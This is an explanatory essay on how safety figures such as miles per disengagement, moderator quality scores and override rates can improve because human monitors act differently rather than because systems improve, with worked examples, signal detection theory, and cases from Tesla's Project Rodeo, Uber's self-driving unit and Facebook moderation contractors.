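# How organizations improve safety figures by changing the human monitors instead of the system

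## How a safety figure comes to depend on the person watching

A monitor is a person whose job is to watch an automated system and to step in, refuse or correct it when it errs. Safety drivers, for example, sit in self-driving test vehicles, ready to take control. *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 of them about their experience of the job. Content moderators check posts that software has sorted or flagged. People who use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, grant or refuse an agent's requests to run a command or send a message. Doctors, recruiters and benefits officers review a machine's recommendations, and a decision that departs from a recommendation is called an override.

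Organizations count these acts and use the counts as evidence about the machine, or about the machine and its staff together. Four figures of this kind are common:

- Miles per disengagement is the distance a test fleet drives in self-driving mode, divided by the number of disengagements. A disengagement is a switch out of that mode that a company must count under a reporting rule, such as California's. Many disengagements are takeovers, in which the safety driver takes control from the vehicle.
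- The quality score is the share of a moderator's audited decisions with which the auditor agrees.
- The approval rate is the share of an AI agent's requests for permission that people grant.
- The override rate is the share of cases in which a reviewer departs from the machine's recommendation.

A safety figure may improve because the system got better or because the people monitoring it acted differently. The override rate is the clearest example, because it can be low when the machine is accurate or when the reviewer no longer reads the files. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organizations, lists low override rates among the warning signs that staff may not be exercising independent judgment.

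### From failure to published number

Three human steps lie between a system's failure and a published count. Somebody has to notice the failure, decide to act on it, and record the act in a form that reaches publication. Written as a product:

reported events = system failures × chance noticed × chance acted on if noticed × chance recorded and published

The two middle chances multiply to give the catch rate, the share of the system's real failures on which the monitor acts.

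Suppose a car drives 100,000 test miles and fails 200 times. Its drivers notice 90% of the failures and act on everything they notice, and the company records every takeover. That makes 180 takeovers and leaves 20 failures unhandled. Now change one factor at a time:

| What changes | Failures | Noticed | Takeovers | Reported | Unhandled failures | Miles per reported takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
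| Nothing | 200 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 20 | 556 |
| The car fails half as often | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 1,111 |
| Drivers act on half of what they notice | 200 | 180 | 90 | 90 | 110 | 1,111 |
| Drivers notice half as much | 200 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 110 | 1,111 |
| The company records half the takeovers | 200 | 180 | 180 | 90 | 20 | 1,111 |

The headline figure doubles in every row after the first. Engineers who halve the car's failures also halve the number that nobody handles, from 20 to 10. A manager who tells drivers to act on half of what they notice gets the same headline figure with 110 unhandled failures, eleven times as many. Most of those 110 may well end harmlessly, because another driver brakes or the lane is empty, and then the figure doesn't count them. The company can also double the figure by recording fewer takeovers, which doesn't change how safe the road is.

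A real change can be subtler than any of these. If drivers notice a fifth less, act on a fifth less of what they notice, and the company records a fifth less of what they do, reports fall by almost half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), though nobody has done anything that looks drastic. The headline figure can even improve while the car gets worse. If the car fails 300 times instead of 200 and drivers act on a third of the failures they notice, there are again 90 takeovers, but 210 failures go unhandled.

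The recording step is easy to overlook because it often involves people who never saw the event. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for organizing human oversight, includes a worked case in which an AI system evaluates job applicants on video. One group of overseers checks individual applicants for anything that may spoil the evaluation, such as poor audio or an accent. Another group watches for shifts in suitability ratings between subgroups of applicants, and compliance staff assess whether the issues that reach them are fairness issues. A problem that the first group spots therefore becomes an official fairness problem only after someone else agrees.

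The product also omits false alarms, the interventions monitors make when the system was not failing, which are counted along with the rest. Among ordinary drivers, false alarms may be the larger part. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites a test-group study of everyday driving in which most driver-initiated takeovers were optional. Drivers were adjusting the car's behavior to their own wishes, in situations that had nothing to do with traffic. Individual drivers also intervened consistently in a few particular curves on their commute and left similar curves alone. Safety drivers have training and instructions that commuters lack, so the proportion will not carry over to them. Still, a fall in takeovers can come from fewer failures, fewer failures being caught, or fewer needless interventions, and the raw count does not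 separate these.

### Ability and willingness

A driver who takes over less often may have become worse at spotting trouble, or may want more evidence before acting. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Psychologists first used it in perception experiments where listeners had to say whether a faint tone had sounded, and later applied it to medical diagnosis, factory inspection and jury decisions.

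As the car approaches a junction, the safety driver continually judges how wrong things look, noticing perhaps that the braking seems late or that the car is too close to the curb. This judgment is noisy, because a car that is coping well sometimes looks alarming and a car that is about to fail sometimes looks fine. Across many harmless moments, the driver's sense of trouble follows roughly a bell curve. Across many real failures, it follows another bell curve, which is further to the right but overlaps the first. The driver acts when the sense of trouble passes a threshold, which is the amount of evidence a monitor requires before acting.

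The hit rate, which for a monitor is the catch rate, is the part of the failure curve that lies above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the part of the harmless curve that lies above it. Both rates rise when a driver lowers the threshold and fall when the driver raises it. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that the two curves have to overlap less for hits to increase while false alarms decrease. Better training might reduce the overlap, as might a clearer view of what the car is about to do.

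Two numbers describe the monitor:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. When d′ is 0, the monitor cannot tell failures from harmless moments. The threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks is c. A positive c means the monitor is reluctant to act, and a negative c means the monitor is eager to act.

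A driver who catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless moments has d′ = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and c = 0. If the same driver catches 60% and raises false alarms in 1% after a supervisor talks to them about unnecessary takeovers, then d′ = 0.25 + 2.33 = 2.58 and c = −½ (0.25 − 2.33) = 1.04. The driver can still tell failures from harmless moments as well as before. Both rates fell because the driver's threshold for raising an alarm rose by about one standard deviation.

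The effect on a published count of takeovers depends on how many harmless moments there are. Suppose the car's 200 failures are mixed with 1,000 moments that look worrying but are harmless. Before the talk, the driver takes over 280 times, 180 of them for real failures. Afterwards, the driver takes over 130 times, 120 of them for real failures. Takeovers have fallen by more than half, while unhandled failures have risen from 20 to 80.

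An accuracy score is no better. The driver made the right call in 1,080 of the 1,200 moments before the talk (90%) and in 1,110 of them after it (92.5%). An auditor who marked every decision right or wrong would therefore report an improvement, even though the number of missed failures quadrupled. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that most common performance measures, including the hit rate alone and the proportion of correct responses, mix sensitivity with willingness.

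The higher threshold may still be right. The supervisor has accepted 60 more unhandled failures in exchange for 90 fewer needless takeovers, which also do harm. A sudden grab at the wheel can startle the drivers behind, and the engineers never learn what the car would have done. On these numbers, the higher threshold reduces total harm if a needless takeover does more than two-thirds of the harm of an unhandled failure. That is plausible if the typical failure is a clumsy lane change, but very hard to believe if it is a missed pedestrian. Choosing the threshold is a judgment about safety in both cases, and a takeover count doesn't show that anyone has made it.

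Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the same theory to people who oversee AI. In their terms, sensitivity is how well a person can detect a system's errors, and response bias is the person's tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one. Their paper argues for a framework and does not measure real overseers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes two failures that are familiar in the wider literature: people rely too much on a system and miss its errors, or they trust it too little, or themselves too much, and override correct outputs. It also cites cases in which human operators caught a machine's mistakes.

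The formulas fully separate ability from willingness only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal width is often doubtful. Testing it requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings, rather than yes-or-no decisions. A more basic problem is that both rates need denominators. Calculating a catch rate requires the total number of failures, including those nobody caught, and a log of takeovers does not include the uncaught ones.

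### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Economists and social scientists met the same difficulty in other statistics long before self-driving cars existed. In the early 1970s central banks began to base policy on the growth of the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked incomes and inflation most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed a law that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He wrote in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that he had meant it as a humorous throwaway line, based on only limited observation. Most people now quote a later restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes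 a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The original wording is more useful here because it concerns a relationship between two things. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stressed that such a regularity can be genuine and still depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Likewise, the link between takeovers and a car's failures may hold well for years while drivers keep the same instructions, hours and pay, but the numbers from those years become a poor guide once any of these changes.

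According to Goodhart's entry, authorities that set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may adjust their own behavior or look away when they see the people they regulate manipulating the result. The popular version omits this point. A regulator or board that has praised a falling disengagement rate similarly has little reason to ask how the rate fell.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programs, proposed a related law in the 1970s. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it become, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This goes beyond Goodhart's law because it predicts damage to the activity as well as to the number. One of Campbell's examples was the police clearance rate,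 the proportion of crimes that a department solves. Departments under pressure could make the rate misleading by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. They could also undermine justice itself by rewarding a burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of old burglaries, including some he had perhaps not committed. The table above includes both kinds of damage. Omitting takeovers from a report distorts the statistic, while teaching drivers to hold back also weakens the protection they provide.

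Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and neither law includes an estimate of how much figures are distorted or how often. Both laws are good reasons to be suspicious of a figure when money or permission depends on it, but they cannot show that any particular figure has been distorted.

### Five routes to a better number

An organization can alter the human factors in the chain in five ways. An instruction tells monitors when to act. An incentive, such as pay per decision or a speed target, discourages careful checking. Fatigue sets in over long shifts in which almost nothing happens. A penalty for dissent, such as a required written explanation or a bad mark, follows each refusal or override. Selective counting changes which of the monitors' acts are included in the published total, without changing how the monitors behave.

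Laboratory evidence is clearest for the effect of instructions. Kornbrot, in *Signal Detection Theory*, reanalyzed data from a discrimination experiment and found that participants could deliberately shift their response bias, on all but one measure of it. Research reviewed by Stanislaw and Todorov found that the way a judge defines reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. After discovering that colleagues disagreed about the same X-rays partly because their thresholds differed, radiologists adopted a routine of reading all images with a low threshold and then re-examining the positives with a high one.

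Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as they tire during a shift. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in bias, with inspectors requiring more evidence before they call an item faulty. When that is the cause, a remedy aimed at their eyesight would fail. Fatigue therefore can't be assigned only to the "noticed" step of the chain, or instructions only to the "acted on" step. What an organization does to its monitors can affect either step, and the organization has to measure to find out which.

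All five routes can produce a misleading figure without anyone intending it. The supervisor who discourages needless takeovers may be right about their dangers. A platform with millions of posts to review has to care about speed, and a hospital has good reason to ask a doctor why she departed from a recommendation that is usually correct. Any reporting rule needs a definition, so somebody has to decide whether to count a takeover to let an ambulance pass. Self-interest can influence these decisions. Campbell (1969) observed in *Reforms as experiments* that most administrators prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control, especially when the results will be published. But he called this preference wise, because administrators have to promise more than they can usually deliver.

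Monitors can become less attentive without anyone deciding that they should. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research which found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. When failures are rare, watching closely is tedious and seldom finds anything. A company that improves its system but leaves its monitors' pay and duties unchanged may therefore lose some of their vigilance. Its intervention figures would then improve both because the system fails less often and because the monitors catch a smaller share of its failures, and its managers would be no better able than the public to tell how much each contributed.

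Evidence about monitors, figures and motives needs separate treatment. Interviews in which drivers describe holding back from taking over would show an effect on monitors. A published rate that jumps in the month drivers' instructions change, while the car's software stays the same, would show an effect on the figure. Showing intent to mislead would require more, such as a message in which a manager asks for fewer takeovers because of how the number will look, and outsiders rarely see such messages.

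## Instructions that tell safety drivers when to take over

A company can change how often its safety drivers intervene by telling them how long to wait. Trouble on the road usually develops over several seconds, and the driver can act at any point. A driver told to wait for more evidence of a problem intervenes later, when the car is closer to whatever it might hit.

While the driver waits, the car sometimes corrects itself and the driver never takes over. Otherwise the driver takes over with less room to stop. Suppose a test car travels at 30 mph, or 44 feet per second. Over 100,000 miles it has 1,000 worrying moments, each beginning with a stationary obstacle four seconds ahead. Each second, the car resolves half of the remaining moments. After deciding to act, a driver needs half a second to reach the brake and then 42 feet to stop.

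| Driver waits | Takeovers | Miles per takeover | Distance left when braking starts | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 154 feet | 112 feet |
| 1 second | 500 | 200 | 110 feet | 68 feet |
| 2 seconds | 250 | 400 | 66 feet | 24 feet |
| 3 seconds | 125 | 800 | 22 feet | None: the car hits the obstacle at about 21 mph |

Each extra second the driver waits doubles the headline figure. Nobody gets hurt at waits of up to two seconds, so a manager who watches both takeovers and crashes sees only improvement. But a driver who waits two seconds has 24 feet to spare, which the car covers in about half a second, and a glance at the mirror could use that up. In this invented example, a company might also reasonably want drivers to wait a little, because 875 of the most cautious driver's 1,000 takeovers interrupted a car that would have recovered within three seconds.

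### What safety drivers in China reported

Companies differ in how soon they want safety drivers to take over. Between March and July 2022, Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight companies in China, 11 of whom had worked for more than one company. Many said that their employers set takeover criteria to suit corporate strategy. Companies that cared most about efficient testing and good takeover data were more likely to ask drivers to relax their criteria. One driver's employer wanted drivers to be "less sensitive to takeovers", because taking over immediately prevents the company from seeing how abnormally the car would have reacted. Companies that put test safety first were more likely to demand early takeovers. Another driver's boss warned that anyone who tested the car's limits was risking company property and their own safety, so that team rarely tested them.

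In calm conditions, most drivers followed the company's guidance to tighten or relax their criteria for taking over. They said that in emergencies they ignored it and acted on instinct. Twenty-one of the 26 drivers preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right. One said they would still overrule the car after it had been right many times.

This suggests that an employer has a lot of influence over borderline takeovers and much less over desperate ones. That is only partly reassuring, because an instruction to relax takes effect before the driver has recognized an emergency. In the example above, a driver who waits two seconds because the moment looks ordinary, and then reacts instantly, has only 24 feet to spare. One interviewed driver pointed out that some situations develop too fast for a takeover to change the outcome. Drivers also said engineers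 usually gave them only a rough idea of what a new software version would do. So they had to learn on public roads which odd behavior the car would recover from.

The drivers had their own reasons to take over early. Employers commonly judged them on mileage, hours and, most of all, accident rate. Eight drivers said that an accident could lead to punishment or dismissal. Under Chinese law they were also responsible for traffic violations the car committed while driving itself, and a company could compensate them for a fine but not for lost license points. When an employer asks for later takeovers, which give it data, the driver therefore bears much of the legal risk.

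If drivers took over less often under relaxed criteria, their own accounts suggest that they were not also noticing less. Twenty-four said that monitoring the car took much more attention than driving it, few said that their attention declined, and some said that it rose during long drives. They worked on busy city streets and typically drove for no more than an hour at a time, so the finding may not extend to duller routes.

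All of this evidence is self-reported. Safety drivers who admit that their attention drifts are admitting to neglect of duty, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of the work may have kept people from speaking critically. The researchers found participants through professional communities, social platforms and personal contacts, and they do not say how many drivers had received each kind of instruction. Drivers can probably report accurately what a supervisor told them, but they are less likely to know how many tenths of a second they wait or what they would do in a crisis they have not faced. The study is good evidence that such instructions exist and that drivers believe they follow them. It includes no takeover counts from before and after an instruction, so it can't show how much any company's figure changed.

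### Tesla's Project Rodeo

The most extreme instruction on record comes from Tesla. In October 2024, Business Insider published an investigation of Project Rodeo, a group of test drivers who tested the limits of the company's driver-assistance software, including the system it calls Full Self-Driving. The reporters interviewed nine current and former Rodeo drivers and three engineers, most of whom asked for anonymity.

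Rodeo had several teams. According to Braga (2024), in *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*, a "golden manual" team drove by the book without driver assistance, while a "critical intervention" team let the software handle the whole drive and stepped in only to prevent a collision. According to passages from the investigation in Electrek's *Tesla self-driving test driver*, the critical intervention drivers let the software continue when it made a mistake. Drivers and internal documents described cars that rolled through red lights, swerved into other lanes or failed to follow speed limits. The drivers said they left the software in control because supervisors encouraged them to avoid taking over.

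Braga recounts that supervisors also told drivers they had taken over too soon, even when the situation had become uncomfortable. John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst, said he was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard. He said nobody told him outright to break the law for data, but it was strongly implied. Another former driver was out with a trainer when the car came within about three feet of a cyclist, who jumped off his bike in terror. The driver stamped on the brakes, and the trainer called it "perfect".

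The account is credible because three members of the critical-intervention team and five other drivers who knew its mission described the same training, and internal documents support part of what they said. Still, interviews with nine people cannot show how common the practice was across Tesla's test fleet. None of them reported an accident, but that is weak evidence of safety because the safety margin can shrink a lot before anyone crashes.

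The instruction to wait also seems to have spread beyond the few experienced drivers it was meant for. Braga reports that Rodeo drivers outside the critical-intervention team felt pressure to let risky situations continue, or even create them, in order to keep their jobs. Neither account connects the instruction to a published safety figure, and the engineers gave a different reason for it.

### The case for waiting

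Discouraging early takeovers was meant to produce better data. A former engineer on the project told Business Insider that when drivers intervene too early, the team never sees the moment that would explain the car's decision. Another compared an over-cautious driver to a parent who never lets go of a child's bicycle.

These instructions respond to a real problem. For 23 of the 26 drivers in the Chinese study, taking control switched the automation off. If a car drifts toward a parked van and the driver steers away, the engineers who read the log don't know whether the car was about to correct itself. If they record a failure when there was none, they may make the software too cautious. Drivers in China said that overly cautious cars stopped so readily that other vehicles were more likely to run into them from behind. Engineers can replay the scene in a simulator, but they have to guess how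 everyone else on the road would have reacted.

An instruction that prevented only unnecessary takeovers would lower the takeover count and bring it closer to what readers assume it measures. But an instruction is unlikely to be that precise, because drivers can't tell in advance which worrying moments are harmless.

How much the data is worth depends on where the driver waits. If the car hesitates on an empty road, the engineers may learn something at almost no risk to anyone. One driver in China admitted to waiting occasionally out of curiosity, against the rules and only when no other cars were around. The argument for waiting is much weaker when a cyclist is three feet away. The driver brakes in the end, so the log still stops before the outcome, and waiting adds only another second or so of recording. Engineers can learn some of the same things without public roads. Electrek notes that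 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reportedly has a team doing similar work in closed environments with dummies. The best remaining argument for public roads is that they produce situations nobody thought to stage on a closed track, although the cyclist in the Rodeo account had not agreed to help collect them.

### How a disengagement count rewards late takeovers

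A company may give its safety drivers the same instruction whether it wants good data or a low disengagement count. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has explained why a company might want a low count. Companies reveal little about their progress, so the press and investors rank them by the disengagement counts that California makes them report. A company that tells its drivers to be extra quick to take over looks worse in that ranking. Its competitors therefore have a reason to make their drivers a little slower to take over, and they can persuade themselves that a borderline case was probably safe enough.

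The effect could be large. In the earlier signal-detection example, the driver's takeovers fell from 280 to 130 after a talk with a supervisor. Over 100,000 miles, that would raise the driver's figure from 357 miles per takeover to 769 with no change to the car. Two companies with identical vehicles could publish those two numbers, and the one with the more cautious drivers would look less than half as good. Koopman adds that better driver training or a first week of testing in the rain can also worsen the figure, although both may be signs of progress.

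To show where the incentive leads, Koopman describes a test car about to run a red light late at night. The driver's employer has told them to make sure the disengagement numbers look good. They see no cross traffic and let the car go through. Koopman says he made this case up, and he does not accuse companies of doing such things on purpose. Cars in Project Rodeo did roll through red lights while their drivers held back, but those drivers and engineers said they did it for the data.

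His argument works in practice only if companies can change their drivers' thresholds for taking over and care about the disengagement rate. The Chinese interviews suggest that companies can change the thresholds, at least in calm conditions. As for the rate, Waymo (2019) announced on its blog that its disengagement rate in California had dropped by 50% in 2018, to one per 11,017 miles, and said that such reports help the state understand how well a self-driving car is doing its job. A company that advertises its disengagement rate has a reason to keep it low, but this is not evidence that Waymo's drivers held back from taking over.

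Robbie Miller, a former operations manager at Uber, said that the metric gives safety drivers an incentive not to disengage in unsafe situations, and that companies inflate it to appear further along. The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) quotes him at length but questions how much of his analysis was a sales pitch, since he had become chief safety officer at a company developing driver-assistance systems for trucks. His claim about safety drivers includes no example of one who avoided disengaging to improve the metric.

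A crash, however, harms a company far more than a mediocre disengagement rate does, and the driver can lose their job over it. This should keep most companies from telling drivers to gamble on a likely collision. It is much less of a deterrent in the borderline cases that worry Koopman, where waiting is nearly always harmless. If letting one such moment pass carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash, and a fleet lets 5,000 of them pass in a year, the company should expect a serious crash about every two years, even though no individual driver would feel they had taken much of a risk.

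### Uber's "bad experience" measure

Uber's self-driving unit kept several counts at once, so its records give some idea of how much room drivers had. An internal performance report from March 2017, which Anand, in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, described for BuzzFeed News, used three measures:

- Miles per intervention of any kind.
- Miles per critical intervention, in which the system handed back control or the driver took it to prevent a likely collision.
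- Miles per "bad experience", in which the car braked too hard, jerked forcefully or otherwise behaved in a way that might startle passengers.

The cars averaged 1.3 miles per intervention and 7 miles per bad experience on a loop at Arizona State University in the week of March 5. They covered 449 miles there, which implies roughly 345 interventions, none of which met Uber's definition of critical. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Anand that safety drivers appeared to intervene regularly out of caution, even when no accident was imminent. Uber could probably have improved its headline rate a great deal by asking drivers to be less cautious.

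Takeovers overall became slightly more frequent in early 2017, while those that prevented a serious accident became rarer. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* gives other leaked figures, which show the fleet averaging 0.9 miles per intervention in January and 0.8 in mid-March. Over a similar period, Fortune (2017) reported, takeovers to prevent a serious accident became significantly rarer, at one every 200 miles. On those numbers, about one takeover in 250 prevented a serious accident. The car may have become safer while its drivers became warier, or Uber may have sent it onto harder roads. Anyone who saw only the total would have concluded that the program wasn't improving.

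The bad-experience measure scores the car's movements, so a safety driver can't improve it just by waiting longer to take over. Engineers can improve it by improving how well the car detects things, or by making it respond to less of what it detects. The second method leaves more for the safety driver to catch. Seven current and former employees of the unit told Business Insider in 2018 that this trade-off became acute a few months before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March of that year.

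In November 2017, according to an email that Business Insider saw, the product team asked engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics" and set a limit of one bad experience per ride for a big year-end demonstration. Insiders said engineers could easily tune the car for smoothness, but with such immature software this meant keeping it from responding to some of what it detected, real or not. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's hard braking and swerving in emergencies. They said sudden maneuvers were dangerous if the safety driver did not take over in time and other motorists were not paying attention. They relied on the safety driver to deal with real threats. One employee observed that gentler responses might also produce a smoother ride. A few weeks later, the engineers restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its hard braking.

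The engineers' email gives no sign that the smoothness target prompted their decision, though the order of events suggests it may have. The insiders also disagreed about motive. Some thought managers wanted their new chief executive to believe the car was further along than it was. Others blamed poor communication, saying one team didn't know what another had switched off.

Uber formally instructed its drivers to step in rather than hold back. The *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the crash records that Uber required drivers to hover over the wheel and brake pedal and to take control if the car ran a red light, strayed into another lane or made any unsafe maneuver. The drivers' bonus program graded professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and did not mention takeovers.

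Safety drivers may also face informal pressure, apart from any formal instructions. Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture* cites documents and half a dozen employees as indicating that the head of the unit wanted to show the chief executive impressive metrics such as miles driven. Ryan Kelley, a former safety driver, described intense pressure in December 2017 to log as many miles as possible. Yet Uber said it fired Kelley for letting the car roll through a stop sign and failing to report it, which would mean it punished a missed takeover. Kelley denied the incident and believed he lost his job for raising safety concerns.

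The most telling evidence comes from Uber, which wrote in its November 2018 safety report that some of its ways of measuring progress before the crash had created "perverse incentives". Business Insider explained the problem as a fixation on miles driven without human help, which could make employees feel pressured not to take control even when they should. Uber's internal audit after the crash also recommended revising how it measured drivers' performance to reward safety. Together these amount to an admission that the incentive existed. They do not show how many takeovers it suppressed, and Arizona did not require Uber to publish a takeover count that this suppression could have improved.

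### Separating data collection from a better number

The time drivers have to spare when they take over could help show whether takeovers have become rarer because the software has improved or because drivers are waiting longer. If the software has improved, the time to spare should stay about the same, whereas it shrinks if drivers are waiting longer. The comparison has to involve similar situations, such as left turns at the same junction, because a car that has learned to handle the easy problems will leave its drivers with the hard ones.

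A company could measure the effect of a new instruction more reliably by giving it to a random half of its drivers and keeping the software and routes the same for everyone. If drivers under the old instruction take over 180 times and those under the new one take over 90 times in the same number of miles, the instruction alone doubles the miles per takeover. The company could then remove that effect from any improvement it announces.

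Neither method reveals why the company gave the instruction, but its other choices can. If an organization wants data, it should have engineers who label and study the moments when drivers hold off. It would probably choose particular maneuvers, use experienced drivers and stop once it had learned enough. Its supervisors would criticize takeovers that came too late as well as those that came too early. An instruction that covers every mile in the public count, with no one assigned to review the results, would look much more like an attempt to improve the figure. Tesla's critical-intervention team resembles data collection, since it was a specialized group with engineers waiting for its recordings. But the praise for a near miss with a cyclist suggests that nobody was criticizing drivers for taking over too late.

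A company could also record when a driver would normally have taken over. A second person in the car might press a button at that point while the car continued, so the company would keep the old count as well as the new data. If it then published only the lower count, without the date it changed the instruction, its wish to collect data could explain why its drivers waited but not why it left out the higher count.

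## Quotas and accuracy scores for content moderators

Content moderators have to make a decision about every post that reaches them, and leaving a post up counts as a decision. Their figures therefore include the times they don't intervene, unlike a safety driver's takeover count. Employers therefore track how many decisions moderators make and how often an auditor agrees with them, but both numbers can rise while the decisions get worse.

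### From the queue to the score

*QUEST* (2021), a paper on how Facebook runs its review queue, explains that a post enters the queue when a user reports it or software flags it as a possible violation. By 2020, users and software were reporting more than three million items a day, according to *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report for New York University's Stern business school. Most of the people who reviewed them worked for contractors such as Cognizant, Accenture and CPL Resources. A moderator could ignore a post, delete it or mark it as disturbing, and had to pick the reason from a long menu. Correctly removing a post but picking the wrong reason counted as an error.

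Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, pieced together the rest of the process at Cognizant's site in Phoenix, Arizona, from interviews with a dozen current and former employees. One of them, whom he calls Miguel, reviewed up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. His score came about as follows:

1. Facebook randomly picked 50 or 60 of his roughly 1,500 weekly decisions.
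2. An auditor, also a Cognizant employee, reviewed them for a dollar an hour more than Miguel earned.
3. Miguel could dispute any decision the auditor marked wrong. Moderators called winning a dispute "getting the point back". Cognizant later made them get a senior colleague's approval before a dispute could go to the auditor.
4. Facebook's own staff audited some of the auditor's decisions, and the combined results produced an accuracy score.
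5. Once a moderator's score fell below 95%, their job was at risk. Cognizant offered coaching and a remedial program before it fired anyone, though three former moderators said the program was often a pretext for managing people out.

Facebook told its contractors to put the accuracy score above everything else. The Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s and never held 95% for long. Barrett reports that moderation sites generally aim for 98%. Two former moderators in Dublin told him that CPL had dismissed them because their accuracy had fallen to the mid-90s.

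Moderators' pay often depends on targets too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ) spoke to about 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries. TBIJ's *My two years reporting on Big Tech’s hidden scandal* (2025) reports that nearly all moderators' pay varied with performance, with bonuses of up to a quarter of total salary. Many interviewees thought their targets were attainable, while others found them unsustainable.

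### Agreement is not correctness

Miguel had a low opinion of his score because, he told Newton, "Accuracy is only judged by agreement." If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, Cognizant got credit for a correct decision.

Suppose a moderator has only two options, keep or remove, and gets a share *m* of decisions right. The auditor gets a share *a* right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then:

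quality score = *ma* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*)

The second term covers posts that both people got wrong, which count as successes. The score also depends heavily on how the two people reach their answers:

| How they decide | Moderator correct | Auditor correct | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Independently, after the moderator halves their errors | 95% | 90% | 86% |
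| The auditor sees the moderator's answer and lets half of all disagreements pass | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Both follow the same shortcut, which is right 85% of the time | 85% | 85% | 100% |

Suppose moderators are scored on how often they agree with a second moderator, and each independently gets 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. They agree 82% of the time. If one of them halves their errors, agreement rises four points, to 86%. If both adopt the same crude shortcut and so always make the same decision, agreement rises 18 points, to 100%, even if each now gets 15% of decisions wrong.

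Moderators and auditors are likely to make similar mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Facebook's parent company Meta, point out that the people who measure moderation quality share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they measure. If the rulebook is wrong, nobody inside the process can tell from the figures. The choice of auditors may narrow the range of opinion further. According to Input's summary of a VICE News investigation, Facebook's auditors were moderators with above-average quality scores, which they had earned by agreeing with auditors.

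Newton's interviews show several ways people at Phoenix came to agree on moderation decisions. When Facebook's rules did not explicitly prohibit images of erotic asphyxiation, a team leader announced that pictures of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Moderators and auditors can easily apply a rule like that in the same way, even if Facebook would have chosen a different one. After mass shootings, moderators tried to agree among themselves on how to treat a graphic image, and sometimes settled on the wrong answer until a manager corrected them. Facebook could have resolved more of these questions, but Cognizant's managers discouraged staff from asking, apparently for fear of annoying the client.

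A moderator can also raise the score alone, by guessing what the auditor will think. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) examines this incentive in Community Notes, a program in which users of the social network X write and rate notes on misleading posts. Since September 2022, contributors' eligibility to take part has depended on how well they agree with the program's eventual outcomes. In the paper's model, contributors weigh their own beliefs against the penalty they expect for disagreeing, so they have a reason to predict the consensus instead of reporting what they think. Moderators who could lose their jobs have a stronger reason to do this than Community Notes contributors, who are volunteers and can leave.

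Even with a perfect auditor, a moderator can have a high accuracy score and a poor catch rate, as the safety driver did in the earlier example. The gap can be wider when most posts are harmless. A policy manager at Phoenix told Newton that most of what moderators saw was mild. If 5% of posts broke the rules, a moderator who missed two of every five violations and got everything else right would score 98%. Someone who left up every post would score 95% and meet the Phoenix target.

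### Chance and disputes

Input reports that Facebook's moderators could make only four or five mistakes a month, a 2% error limit. This implies that auditors checked about 200 to 250 of each moderator's decisions a month, which fits Newton's account of 50 or 60 audits a week, or 200 to 240 in four weeks.

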